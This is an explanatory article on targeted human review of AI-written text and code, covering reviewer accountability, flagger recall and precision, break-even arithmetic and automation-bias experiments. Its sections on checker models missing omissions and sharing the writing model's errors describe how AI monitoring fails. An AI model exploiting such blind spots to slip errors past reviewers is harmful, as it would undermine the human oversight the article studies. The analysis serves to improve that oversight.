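# Accountability of human reviewers when AI output is checked only where it is flagged

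## What is targeted review, and what does it mean to be accountable for it?

In targeted review, a person concentrates on checking the parts of a piece of work that a tool, a rule or another person has marked as risky. Customs officers and auditors have long worked this way. Organisations now do the same with text, code and analysis written by AI, because AI systems produce more than people have time to read closely. The reviewer usually also approves the work, and has to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong. People disagree about whether marking the risky parts helps reviewers meet that obligation or encourages them to neglect the rest.

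For example, a language model might draft a hospital discharge summary, the letter that goes to a patient's family doctor when the patient leaves the ward. The model works from the hospital record, and a checking tool highlights five of the draft's 40 statements. The hospital doctor compares those five with the record, corrects two, leaves three as they are, and signs. Statement 23, which is not highlighted, gives the dose of the patient's blood thinner as 10 mg twice a day. That was the dose for the first week of treatment, and the patient should now be on 5 mg twice a day. The family doctor follows the letter and prescribes 10 mg.

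The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Stanford (2026) reports that a drafting tool for discharge summaries stayed in routine use for six months after its pilot ended, until the hospital switched it off in favour of a similar product from its records supplier. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports that physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final notes across 384 discharges in the trial. Medication errors are typical too. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn consultations into clinical notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes, and failures involving allergy and medication information formed the largest group. In a sample of the notes, the rate ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the checker's standard.

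A flag is any mark that warns a reviewer that a part may be wrong, such as the yellow highlights in this letter, a comment in the margin, a risk score or a box drawn on an image. The flagger is whatever decides where the flags go, which can be a model, a written rule or a colleague. The unflagged part is everything the flagger does not flag, which in this letter is 35 statements.

Flagger recall is the share of all real errors that the flagger marks, and flagger precision is the share of its flags that mark a real error. Suppose the letter contains three errors, the two that the doctor corrected and the wrong dose. The flagger marked two of the three errors, so its recall is 67%, and two of its five flags marked a real error, so its precision is 40%. The doctor can calculate precision because she checks every flag, but she cannot calculate recall without knowing how many errors are in the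 statements she did not check.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a flagger for AI-written medical summaries on five collections of documents. It flagged 8% to 24% of sentences and caught 83% to 95% of those that the source didn't support. On discharge summaries, it flagged about eight sentences per document and caught 95% of the unsupported ones. The reported error rates imply that about one in three of those flags was right. About one summary in eight still contained an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged. These figures rely on another language model's labels of which sentences were unsupported. Clinicians labelled the errors in 46 documents from three of the other collections, and the flagger caught 88% of them.

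### Why organisations turn to it

Volume is the main reason, and it shows most clearly in software, where programmers already reviewed each other's changes before merging them. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026. Review capacity was the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*). Half said that each developer now submits at least 25% more changes than before AI coding tools. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if customers worry about a shortage of reviewers, but Meta's internal records show a similar trend. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average code change more than doubled in length within a year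 and that changes per developer rose by 51%. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

Among LeadDev's respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but the review is often not thorough. While 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Only 14% reported clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

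Reviewers also lack cues they could once rely on. When a colleague writes the code, they learn over time where that person is careless, and they can ask what a change is for. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports from workshops with 17 developers that AI-written code looks equally confident throughout, so reviewers fall back on reading every line because any line could be wrong. The developers wanted marks that show where the risk lies. Of 43 practitioners who later watched a demonstration of such a tool, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, though none had used it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, who also rated directing reviewers' attention to the most important concerns among the most useful strategies. Those who used AI to review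 code did not report less difficulty keeping up.

### How flags are made

One way to produce a flag is to measure how unsure the writing model was. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Physics to 1901 instead of 1903. A single uncertainty score for the whole sentence, 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, does not help a reader locate the mistake. Scoring each claim separately points to the date, with 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901". To get these scores, they had a model answer the same prompt many times and counted the fraction of answers in which each claim lacked support. They then trained a small add-on network to predict that fraction from the model's internal activity during one answer, which takes far less computation than generating many answers.

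The weakness of this approach is that it only detects claims that change from one attempt to the next. If a model would write 10 mg every time because 10 mg appears in the record, statement 23 would probably get a low uncertainty score.

A second model can instead compare the draft with its source. In the system of Bedi and colleagues, a cheap model grades every sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the system flags a sentence if its average grade is at or below a cutoff. The developers set the cutoff using documents whose errors they already know. They first decide what share of documents may contain an unsupported sentence without a flag (15% in the main experiments), then choose the lowest cutoff that stays within that limit. A hospital that would tolerate only 5% would see more highlighted sentences in the same letter. The number of highlights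 therefore depends on what rate of misses someone decided to accept, and the doctor who signs the letter may have had no part in that decision.

Second models are also poor at detecting omissions. In the companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) damaged sound clinical notes by adding, altering or removing a fact, then tested whether eight designs of checking model would score the damaged note below the sound one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for removed ones. Having the checker first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note helped, but the better version still caught only 37% of the notes with a missing fact. An omission also leaves no words in the summary to highlight. Bedi and colleagues get around this by marking source sentences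 that the summary may have left out, but on discharge summaries this meant marking about two thirds of the source, some 236 sentences per document. A doctor who has to reread that much is no longer doing targeted review in any useful sense.

Fixed rules require no estimate of whether a passage is wrong. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, authorization rules or database structure should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. A hospital could likewise highlight every sentence that contains a dose. That rule would have flagged statement 23, but it would also have flagged every correct dose in the letter, and it would not have helped a reviewer find a wrong diagnosis.

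### Highlighting, triage and the timing of flags

The doctor in the example has the whole letter in front of her with some of it marked, which is highlighting. Triage sorts whole items, so that unflagged items get less human review or none. The hospital would be practising triage if letters with no flags went out unread.

Meta uses targeted review for code. Its RADAR system gives each change a risk score that predicts how likely it is to cause trouble once live. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, missing the other 40%. Changes with low scores must also pass fixed exclusion rules, automated tests and, for most types of change, an AI reviewer. Some AI-written changes that pass all these checks go live without any human review. For the automated jobs that Meta trusts most, the safer half of changes can qualify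 on risk score, while the default for code written by people is the safest 5%. RADAR has put more than 331,000 changes live, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Much of that gap is to be expected because RADAR selects the safest changes.

The arrangement affects who can later be asked about an error. A doctor who signed a highlighted letter can hardly claim that she had no chance to see statement 23. After triage, there may be no reader to ask, so the questions go to whoever set the threshold.

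The timing of the flags also matters. If the doctor sees the yellow highlighting when she opens the letter, it steers her first reading and creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. If the tool shows the flags only after she has read and corrected the letter herself, they act as a second check on a complete reading. That takes at least as long as reading without flags, so the hospital gives up most of the time it hoped to save.

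### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People use "accountable", "responsible" and "liable" almost interchangeably, and in a case like the wrong dose the three words can point to different people.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if none follow, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. The doctor is accountable for the letter if, say, the hospital's medical director can ask how she checked it and restrict her practice if the answer is poor.

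Moral responsibility concerns whether the doctor deserves blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on people who oversee automated systems such as drones, sets out two conditions. The overseer must understand what goes wrong and how to prevent it, and must have caused the harm or contributed to it. The doctor helped to pass on the wrong dose by signing the letter. It is less clear whether she was in a position to know about the error. She had access to the record, but the hospital may have given her three minutes per letter and told her the tool was reliable.

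Liability is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm, often by paying for it, and it can fall on a hospital even when no individual deserves blame. A reviewer's approval does not necessarily shift such duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that under European and Indian data protection law, accountability stays with the organisation that uses the system. The doctor might therefore have to explain herself to the medical director over the sentence, yet deserve little blame for it and pay nothing.

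Her accountability also depends on what she answers for. If she answers only for the flags, her job was to compare the five flagged statements with the record and settle each one. She did that, so whoever chose the flagger and its cutoff answers for the wrong dose. If she answers for the whole output, her signature covers all 40 statements and the highlights are only an aid.

England's National Health Service takes the second position with its own AI discharge tool. The practitioner responsible for the patient is to review each document fully, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, a report on an April 2026 demonstration. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, said in Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* that it had been assured human sign-off would be the final step but remained concerned about the speed of the rollout.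 Software development has no such settled answer. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. According to Kerner, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

An organisation can easily require reviewers, in writing, to check the whole output but give them only enough time to check the flagged parts. Much of the disagreement about targeted review concerns this gap between what reviewers must check and what they have time to check.

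### Two expectations

Supporters argue that people who are supposed to read everything often don't read it carefully. Gill says they "skim", and some hospital evidence supports him. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents (doctors in training) edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by physicians and some by a language model, without flags on either. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts, although these were 25% longer. Senior physicians then judged the edited AI versions to contain somewhat more confabulation, meaning invented or garbled content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of it was minor, but errors remained after busy doctors had reviewed the full summaries. A doctor does have time to compare five flagged statements with the record, and the medical director can verify afterwards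 that she did. On this view, the flags give meaning to a signature that was otherwise close to a formality.

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still worry about the 35 statements that were not flagged. In workshops run by Heander and colleagues, developers sketched an AI "judge" with traffic lights, where green means that a part is probably correct. A plain sentence in the discharge letter carries no such assurance, since it means only that nothing triggered a flag. Next to a yellow sentence, though, readers can easily mistake it for a green one. A doctor who would have skimmed all 40 statements with mild suspicion may now be suspicious of only the five that were flagged. Her managers may also assume that the rest are probably correct and allow less time for each letter.

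Supporters therefore expect the doctor to be about as likely to notice the wrong dose in statement 23 as she was without flags, or more likely, because she has time to spare. Sceptics expect her chance of noticing it to fall, perhaps by enough to cancel her gains on the five highlighted statements.

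## When does targeted review find more errors than reading everything?

The disagreement turns on quantities that an organisation could measure. Targeted review finds more errors than a full reading without flags when

(flagger recall × detection rate on flagged parts) + ((1 − flagger recall) × detection rate on unflagged parts) > detection rate of a full reading without flags

Of all the errors, the first product is the share reviewers find in flagged parts, and the second is the share they find everywhere else.

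Suppose a batch of discharge letters contains 20 errors, and reviewers find 10 of them when they read everything without flags. The hospital then buys a flagger that marks 42% of the errors, and reviewers find 85% of those. That gives them 7.1 of the 8.4 errors in flagged parts (the fractions are averages over many such batches). If they still find half of the 11.6 errors in unflagged parts, the total is 12.9 and the flags have helped. If they find only 10% of them, the total is 8.3, which is worse than having no flagger. The break-even point is about 25%, so the detection rate on unflagged parts can fall by about half before reviewers find fewer errors than they did without flags. Researchers have measured a drop of this kind in code review.

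The break-even point depends heavily on recall. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Flagger recall | Errors found in flagged parts | Detection rate on unflagged parts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4 | 41% |
| 42% | 7.1 | 25% |
| 55% | 9.4 | 7% |
| 70% | 11.9 | none |

Reviewers who read only the flagged parts will find more than the 10 errors found in a full reading if recall is above about 59%, so a recall of 70% is enough.

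The example assumes that flagged and unflagged errors are equally hard to find, which favors targeted review. Suppose instead that the flags tend to mark obvious errors, and that readers without flags would have found 70% of those and only 36% of the rest (still 10 in total). The flags then add little on the errors they mark, so targeted review finds 11.3 errors instead of 12.9, even if reviewers stay just as careful elsewhere. It still breaks even when reviewers find 25% of the unflagged errors, but they now start from 36%, so a much smaller lapse wipes out the gain.

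In one simulation of benefit payments, a weaker flagger combined with ordinary review did better than a stronger one used alone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models checks on case files, rather than AI-written text, in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their error target with a flagger that marked 60% of detectable errors, and 21 did with one that marked all of them. When ordinary review continued alongside the flags, the figures were 25 and 27. Some types of error never trigger a flag in this model, however good the flagger is at the types it can detect.

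### Severity and time

An error count gives a misspelt clinic name the same weight as a double dose of blood thinner. The hospital can instead weight each error by the harm it does, and replace recall with the share of the total weight that the flagger marks. This can reverse the result at 70% recall. Suppose reviewers ignore the unflagged parts, and each of the six errors there does *w* times as much harm as a flagged one. A full reading prevents half of the total harm, or 7 + 3*w*, and targeted review prevents 11.9. Full reading therefore prevents more harm if the unflagged errors are on average more than about 1.6 times as serious as the flagged ones.

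A typical flagger estimates how likely a passage is to be wrong without considering the consequences of an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a limited review budget should be allocated by combining four factors: the chance of an error, its impact, whether a reviewer could act on it, and the effort of checking. In a test on public data, ranking answers by this combined value did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of them. On a second measure, the combined ranking did better across review budgets, but that advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

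The comparison depends on how much time reviewers have under each method. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that reviewers can properly review only as many outputs as their available hours allow. Above that number, review becomes more lenient and less reliable. The 50% in the example therefore depends on workload. If the hospital doubles the number of letters and hires nobody, a full reading might find 30%, and a flagger that could not beat 50% may easily beat 30%. Cutting time can also weaken targeted review, so a manager who introduces flags and cuts the time per letter should compare the result with what reviewers achieved before the cut.

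The hospital may not notice if targeted review misses more errors than reading everything would. Its records count only the errors that reviewers find, so a fall from 10 to 8.3 looks the same as an improvement in the drafts.

False flags also use up time. With a recall of 42% and a precision of 40%, the flagger produces 21 flags for the batch. At two minutes each, they take 42 minutes, which leaves a reviewer with an hour 18 minutes for everything else. If precision is 20%, there are 42 flags, which need 84 minutes, so the reviewer runs out of time before checking them all. Lowering the flagger's cutoff to raise recall usually lowers precision, so the flagger marks more errors but leaves the reviewer less time for the unflagged text.

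The decision to read the rest of a draft can be based on whether the reading would save more time than it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts, so its results concern the arithmetic more than human behaviour. Nine lookups covered every line of a draft. Each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so a complete check took 27 minutes and saved time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 divided by 600). One lookup caught 32% of the faulty drafts, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The first lookup was far more useful than any later one, which supports targeting, but a reviewer who stopped after three missed over half of the faulty drafts.

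The same calculation applies to the discharge letter. If the doctor needs half a minute for each of the 35 unflagged statements, checking them all takes 17.5 minutes. If each missed error counts as 10 hours lost, the check is worthwhile once about 3% of letters contain an unflagged error, or 6% if she finds only half of them. In the tests by Bedi and colleagues described earlier, about one discharge summary in eight contained an unsupported sentence that was not flagged. That rate is above both thresholds, so under these assumptions the doctor should read the unflagged statements too.

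### What flags tend to miss

A modern flagger can do very well on the errors it was built to catch and still have an overall recall of only 42%, mainly because it misses omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. A flagger that caught 90% of added or altered facts but no omissions would have an overall recall of about 41% if omissions were 54% of errors, and about 13% if they were 86%.

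Models used to check text also have trouble with omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a document. They did poorly, but did much better when a placeholder marked where the text had been. The suggested explanation is that attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one piece of text to another, has trouble representing a gap. A hospital can't add placeholders because it would have to know where the omissions were.

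Using a larger model helps only up to a point. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three models on answer keys with either two wrong items added or two correct items removed. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% and 15% of the removals. The largest caught 38% of the removals, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every key that was already complete, all of which a reviewer would have to check.

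Some newer tools look for omissions by starting from the source document. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces a fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures whether the summary becomes less likely according to the model. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably left the fact out. On 80 matched pairs, this method separated included from omitted facts with scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) trained a detector on older summaries written by clinicians to learn which sentences in a record clinicians usually carry over. The detector then lists important sentences that the AI summary does not cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians judged meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a more elaborate system built on language models.

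People do not seem to share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. A doctor who knows the patient may notice that a letter omits an allergy, but she is much less likely to notice if she spends her time on five highlighted sentences about other things.

The other large gap is errors that a model repeats every time, which uncertainty scores tend to miss. Zhang and colleagues tested how well their flagger, SpanUQ, finds real errors by having independent annotators check 2,000 claims against outside references. The annotators found that 18.6% were wrong. Flagging the 20% of claims that SpanUQ rated most uncertain gave a recall of about 55%, since 10.5% of the remaining claims were wrong. At that recall, reviewers in the example above would need to find 7% of the unflagged errors.

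This method cannot catch many of the errors that remain. Among claims that the model's repeated answers contradicted less than 20% of the time, 5.8% were still wrong. Despite this low rate, the group contained about a quarter of all errors because most claims fall into it. Zhang and colleagues call such errors confident hallucinations. SpanUQ reads the model's internal activity, which might reveal uncertainty that the answers do not show, but its training labels count these claims as safe. Like the sceptics, Zhang and colleagues worry about text without highlights, and they advise against designs that make it look checked.

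### When the flagger resembles the writer

If a second model flags errors, the writing model doesn't have to detect its own, but this helps less if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things. If both learned the same outdated dosing rule, the first will write it into a letter and the second won't flag it. Suppose the second model catches 90% of errors in general, but none of the 40% of the writing model's errors that it shares. It will then catch 54% of the errors in that model's drafts (90% of the remaining 60%), although a test on errors from other sources would have suggested 90%.

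The writer and checker models' errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so that two good models don't look alike just because both are usually right. The correlation was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that on one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the writer and checker are more likely to share the ones that remain.

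Buying the checker from another company reduces the overlap in mistakes but does not remove it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than from variety. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how ordinary language models and specialised "decision models" from two vendors graded text against written criteria, and found that the two kinds were mostly wrong in the same places.

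Disagreement between models is therefore a useful flag, but agreement is weak evidence that a passage is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an internally consistent error, a checker has no contradiction to detect. Giving the flagger the hospital record adds evidence from outside the models, but both models could still get statement 23 wrong. The record contains 10 mg twice a day and a later change to 5 mg. If the second model overlooks the change, as the first one did, it will mark the statement as supported. To learn how often this happens, the hospital needs people to check a sample of unflagged statements.

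### Choosing what people should check

The flaggers described so far mark what looks wrong. Another approach is to flag the places where human attention would improve the outcome most, and two studies have measured its effect.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to give to people with help from AI. It applies to yes-or-no judgements for which the AI states a calibrated probability, meaning that statements rated 80% likely to be true are true 80% of the time. The designer first measures *V*(*x*), which is how often people are right when the AI shows them probability *x*. Always following the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer automates the cases where this exceeds *V*(*x*) and gives the rest to people. One round of measurement is enough to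 predict the accuracy of many different arrangements, provided that people respond to the stated probability and not to how it is worded or which other cases they see.

A 2024 experiment tested the method on fact-checking. The statements came from a database and had been written by human annotators, not AI, using Wikipedia. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. People were more accurate than GPT-4o when it rated a statement between 33% and 69% likely to be true. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had followed GPT-4o's rating.

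A second stage compared ways of dividing the judgments between people and the AI. People working alone were right on 68.9% of statements, and on 72.3% when they saw the AI's probability for every statement. The AI alone was right on 73.3%. Accuracy was highest, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the statements on which it was confident and people decided the rest with its probability shown. It was almost the same, at 74.7%, when people decided the rest without seeing the probability.

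This is triage, and it supports the case for targeted review. The break-even condition also leaves out the errors that reviewers can introduce by changing correct statements to wrong ones. Moehring said in an interview for Krass's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. In a batch with few errors, careless reading of the unflagged parts could introduce more errors than it corrects.

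The experiment also found the loss of effort that sceptics expect. People spent about 40% less time on a statement, and consulted outside sources less often, when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort made people's own judgement 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, but hardly changed its accuracy overall. Most of the shortfall in accuracy came from people trusting their own information too much. Correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI.

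These results only partly apply to highlighted documents. The participants saw a probability for every statement and had to answer each one, whereas a doctor reading a letter sees no probability for an unflagged sentence and doesn't have to respond to it. The experiment also counted all mistakes equally. Automating statements that the AI rates 95% likely to be true means accepting that one in 20 of them is false, and in a discharge letter some of those errors will matter far more than others.

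The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what a newer model would change, assuming that people respond as they did in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search judged 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of cases to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 points more accurate than full automation. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's probability, accuracy would fall to 83%. For this task at least, human checking now improves accuracy in only a small share of cases.

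In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) select parts of a single judgement for human input, instead of selecting cases from a batch. They used about 3,400 human-written papers submitted in 2019 and 2021 to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A language model first scored each paper on ten aspects, such as novelty and the rigour of its evidence. A selection rule then chose the aspects on which to add human judgement. The aim was to predict the average score that the paper's reviewers had given.

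GPT-5-mini was off by 1.9 points on average when asked directly for that score. A statistical model fitted to its ten separate assessments was off by about 0.7, and adding a human judgement of one well-chosen aspect brought the error below 0.55. With two or three human-checked aspects, predictions from the two GPT models' assessments were as good as those based on human judgements of all ten aspects. Gemini 2.0 Flash's assessments were less accurate, so predictions from them needed four or five human-checked aspects to do as well.

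In the simplest version of the method, the value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much human judgements still vary once the AI's assessment is known, and on how strongly that remaining variation predicts the final score. Picking the aspects on which the AI and the reviewers were likely to disagree most, which is close to what an ordinary flagger does, worked less well, as an AI may often misjudge an aspect that has little bearing on the outcome. Tan and colleagues also found that checking the same aspects on every paper worked better than using the AI's scores to choose them for each paper, probably because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more flexible rule. This gives some support for using a fixed rule in a hospital, such as always checking doses.

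The figure of two or three aspects may not apply to targeted review, because nobody in this study reviewed only part of a paper. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from finished reviews, whose writers were supposed to assess the whole paper. A reviewer asked only about novelty and rigour might read differently and miss a flaw in the experiments that would have changed both judgements.

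## Why might reviewers stop checking what is not flagged?

The doctor can see all 40 statements, and nobody has told her to skip the 35 unflagged ones. The break-even arithmetic does not explain why her detection rate on those should fall. Psychologists have several explanations, mostly from research on pilots and on people who search images, and these differ on when the neglect should appear and what would reduce it.

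Researchers who study automation distinguish omission errors from commission errors. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automated aid did not signal it, as when the doctor passes over the 10 mg dose because it is not highlighted. A commission error is following a wrong automated signal despite contradictory evidence. The doctor would make one if the tool flagged a correct dose and she changed it, even though the record in front of her showed the right figure. The dispute about unflagged parts mostly concerns omission errors.

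Reviewers also miss many errors when nothing is flagged. In the planted-error experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. To attribute missed errors to the flags, an experimenter has to show that reviewers without flags find more of the same errors.

### An aid that stayed silent six times

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka made this comparison using a simulated flight, with no AI-generated material. Eighty students each completed eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. The map and gauges produced 100 events in all.

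Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%, so the events were easy to notice for anyone who was watching. Yet the students with the aid did better overall:

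| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | about 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The last two figures for wrong instructions follow from the totals, and for unannounced events any response counted as noticing.

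An organisation that looked only at the totals would adopt the aid, and would be right to on average, but it would not learn that its staff had become far more likely to miss whatever the aid missed. Testing only the unannounced events would lead it to reject a useful tool. The aided students lost about three times as much on each unannounced event as they gained on each correctly announced one. Leaving the wrong instructions aside, the aid would therefore have done more harm than good if it had failed to announce over a quarter of events and students had relied on it just as much. The flagger in the earlier hospital example, with its recall of 42%, misses more than half of the errors.

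On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underrated the aid, so too much trust in it does not seem to explain why they stopped watching for unannounced events. Anyone who believed the lower figure should have expected 19 of them and kept watching.

Trust still seems to have played a part. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the unannounced events, with a correlation of 0.44. The students answered these questions after the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it.

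In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with a similar aid. Skitka told some of them that they must verify every instruction, and taught others about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The training reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. Nothing significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, not even having a partner to share the monitoring. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while an unannounced event gives them no cue to start checking.

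In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research on such aids, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that both kinds of error depend heavily on attention. When several tasks compete for their attention, people give less of it to whatever the automation covers, and they tend to give still less after a long run without visible failures. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone does not prevent it. On this account, a student can consider the aid unreliable and still not look at the gauges. One of Skitka's results fits less well. The aided students did not track the moving target significantly better, so if they took attention away from the gauges, it is unclear where it went.

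Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias also occurs with AI systems, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it has accumulated from tasks done with generative AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Skitka's 41% therefore shows the effect can be large, but it does not predict how many errors a doctor will miss in a letter.

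### The missing flag and the eye-catching one

The simplest explanation, and the one sceptics give, is that reviewers take a missing flag to mean that a statement is correct. A missing flag is some evidence of that. In the discharge letter, three of the 40 statements are wrong (7.5%), but only one of the 35 unflagged statements is (about 3%). The doctor is right to worry less about an unflagged statement, but she would be wrong to treat 3% as zero. If this explanation is correct, reviewers should check unflagged statements less when the flagger has a better reputation, and check more carefully for errors they know it cannot detect, such as omissions. They should also neglect a letter with no flags at all.

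Another explanation is visual capture, in which a conspicuous mark draws the reader's eye whether or not they trust it, leaving less attention for the rest of the page. If this is right, reviewers should read a letter without highlights normally, and an unreliable flagger should distract them as much as a reliable one.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the two. They asked 163 people, most of them online, to look for a letter T among rotated Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no flags. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter on every display with a T and on half of the rest. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Participants had to learn these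 rates from experience.

When the circle surrounded the wrong letter, people with reliable circles found the T 42% of the time, compared with 62% for people with unreliable circles and 63% for people with no circles. The circles looked the same in both groups, so visual capture alone cannot explain the difference. As in Skitka's experiment, the reliable aid still helped overall: people found 78% of all Ts with it and 63% without circles.

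People with reliable circles also stopped searching sooner. They took 3.3 seconds to answer on displays with a circle but no T, and 3.5 seconds on displays with neither, against 4.4 seconds in the group without circles. The faster answers on displays with neither fit the idea that people had learned to rely on the flagger, since there was no circle on the screen to draw the eye. The experiment could not show whether this made them miss more Ts on unflagged displays, because none of those displays contained one.

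Reviewers may still stop checking partly because the flags capture their visual attention. In earlier work by Moher, an eye-catching shape that was never the target also made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets. If this capture matters, showing the flags only after a first reading should help.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Kunar added cancers to some real mammograms and had students without medical training read them. In each condition, the students judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. Boxes also appeared on 225 images without cancer. The flagger therefore had a recall of 60% and a precision of about 20%.

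Kunar's first experiment compared seeing the boxes immediately with answering first and then choosing whether to see them. Students who had the choice asked for the boxes on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

In the second experiment, students answered first and then always saw the boxes. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, and false alarms did not change significantly. The improvement came from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. Answering first slightly raised the miss rate where the box was right, from 6% to 11%, and made no significant difference where there was no box. Students missed the cancers without a box most often either way.

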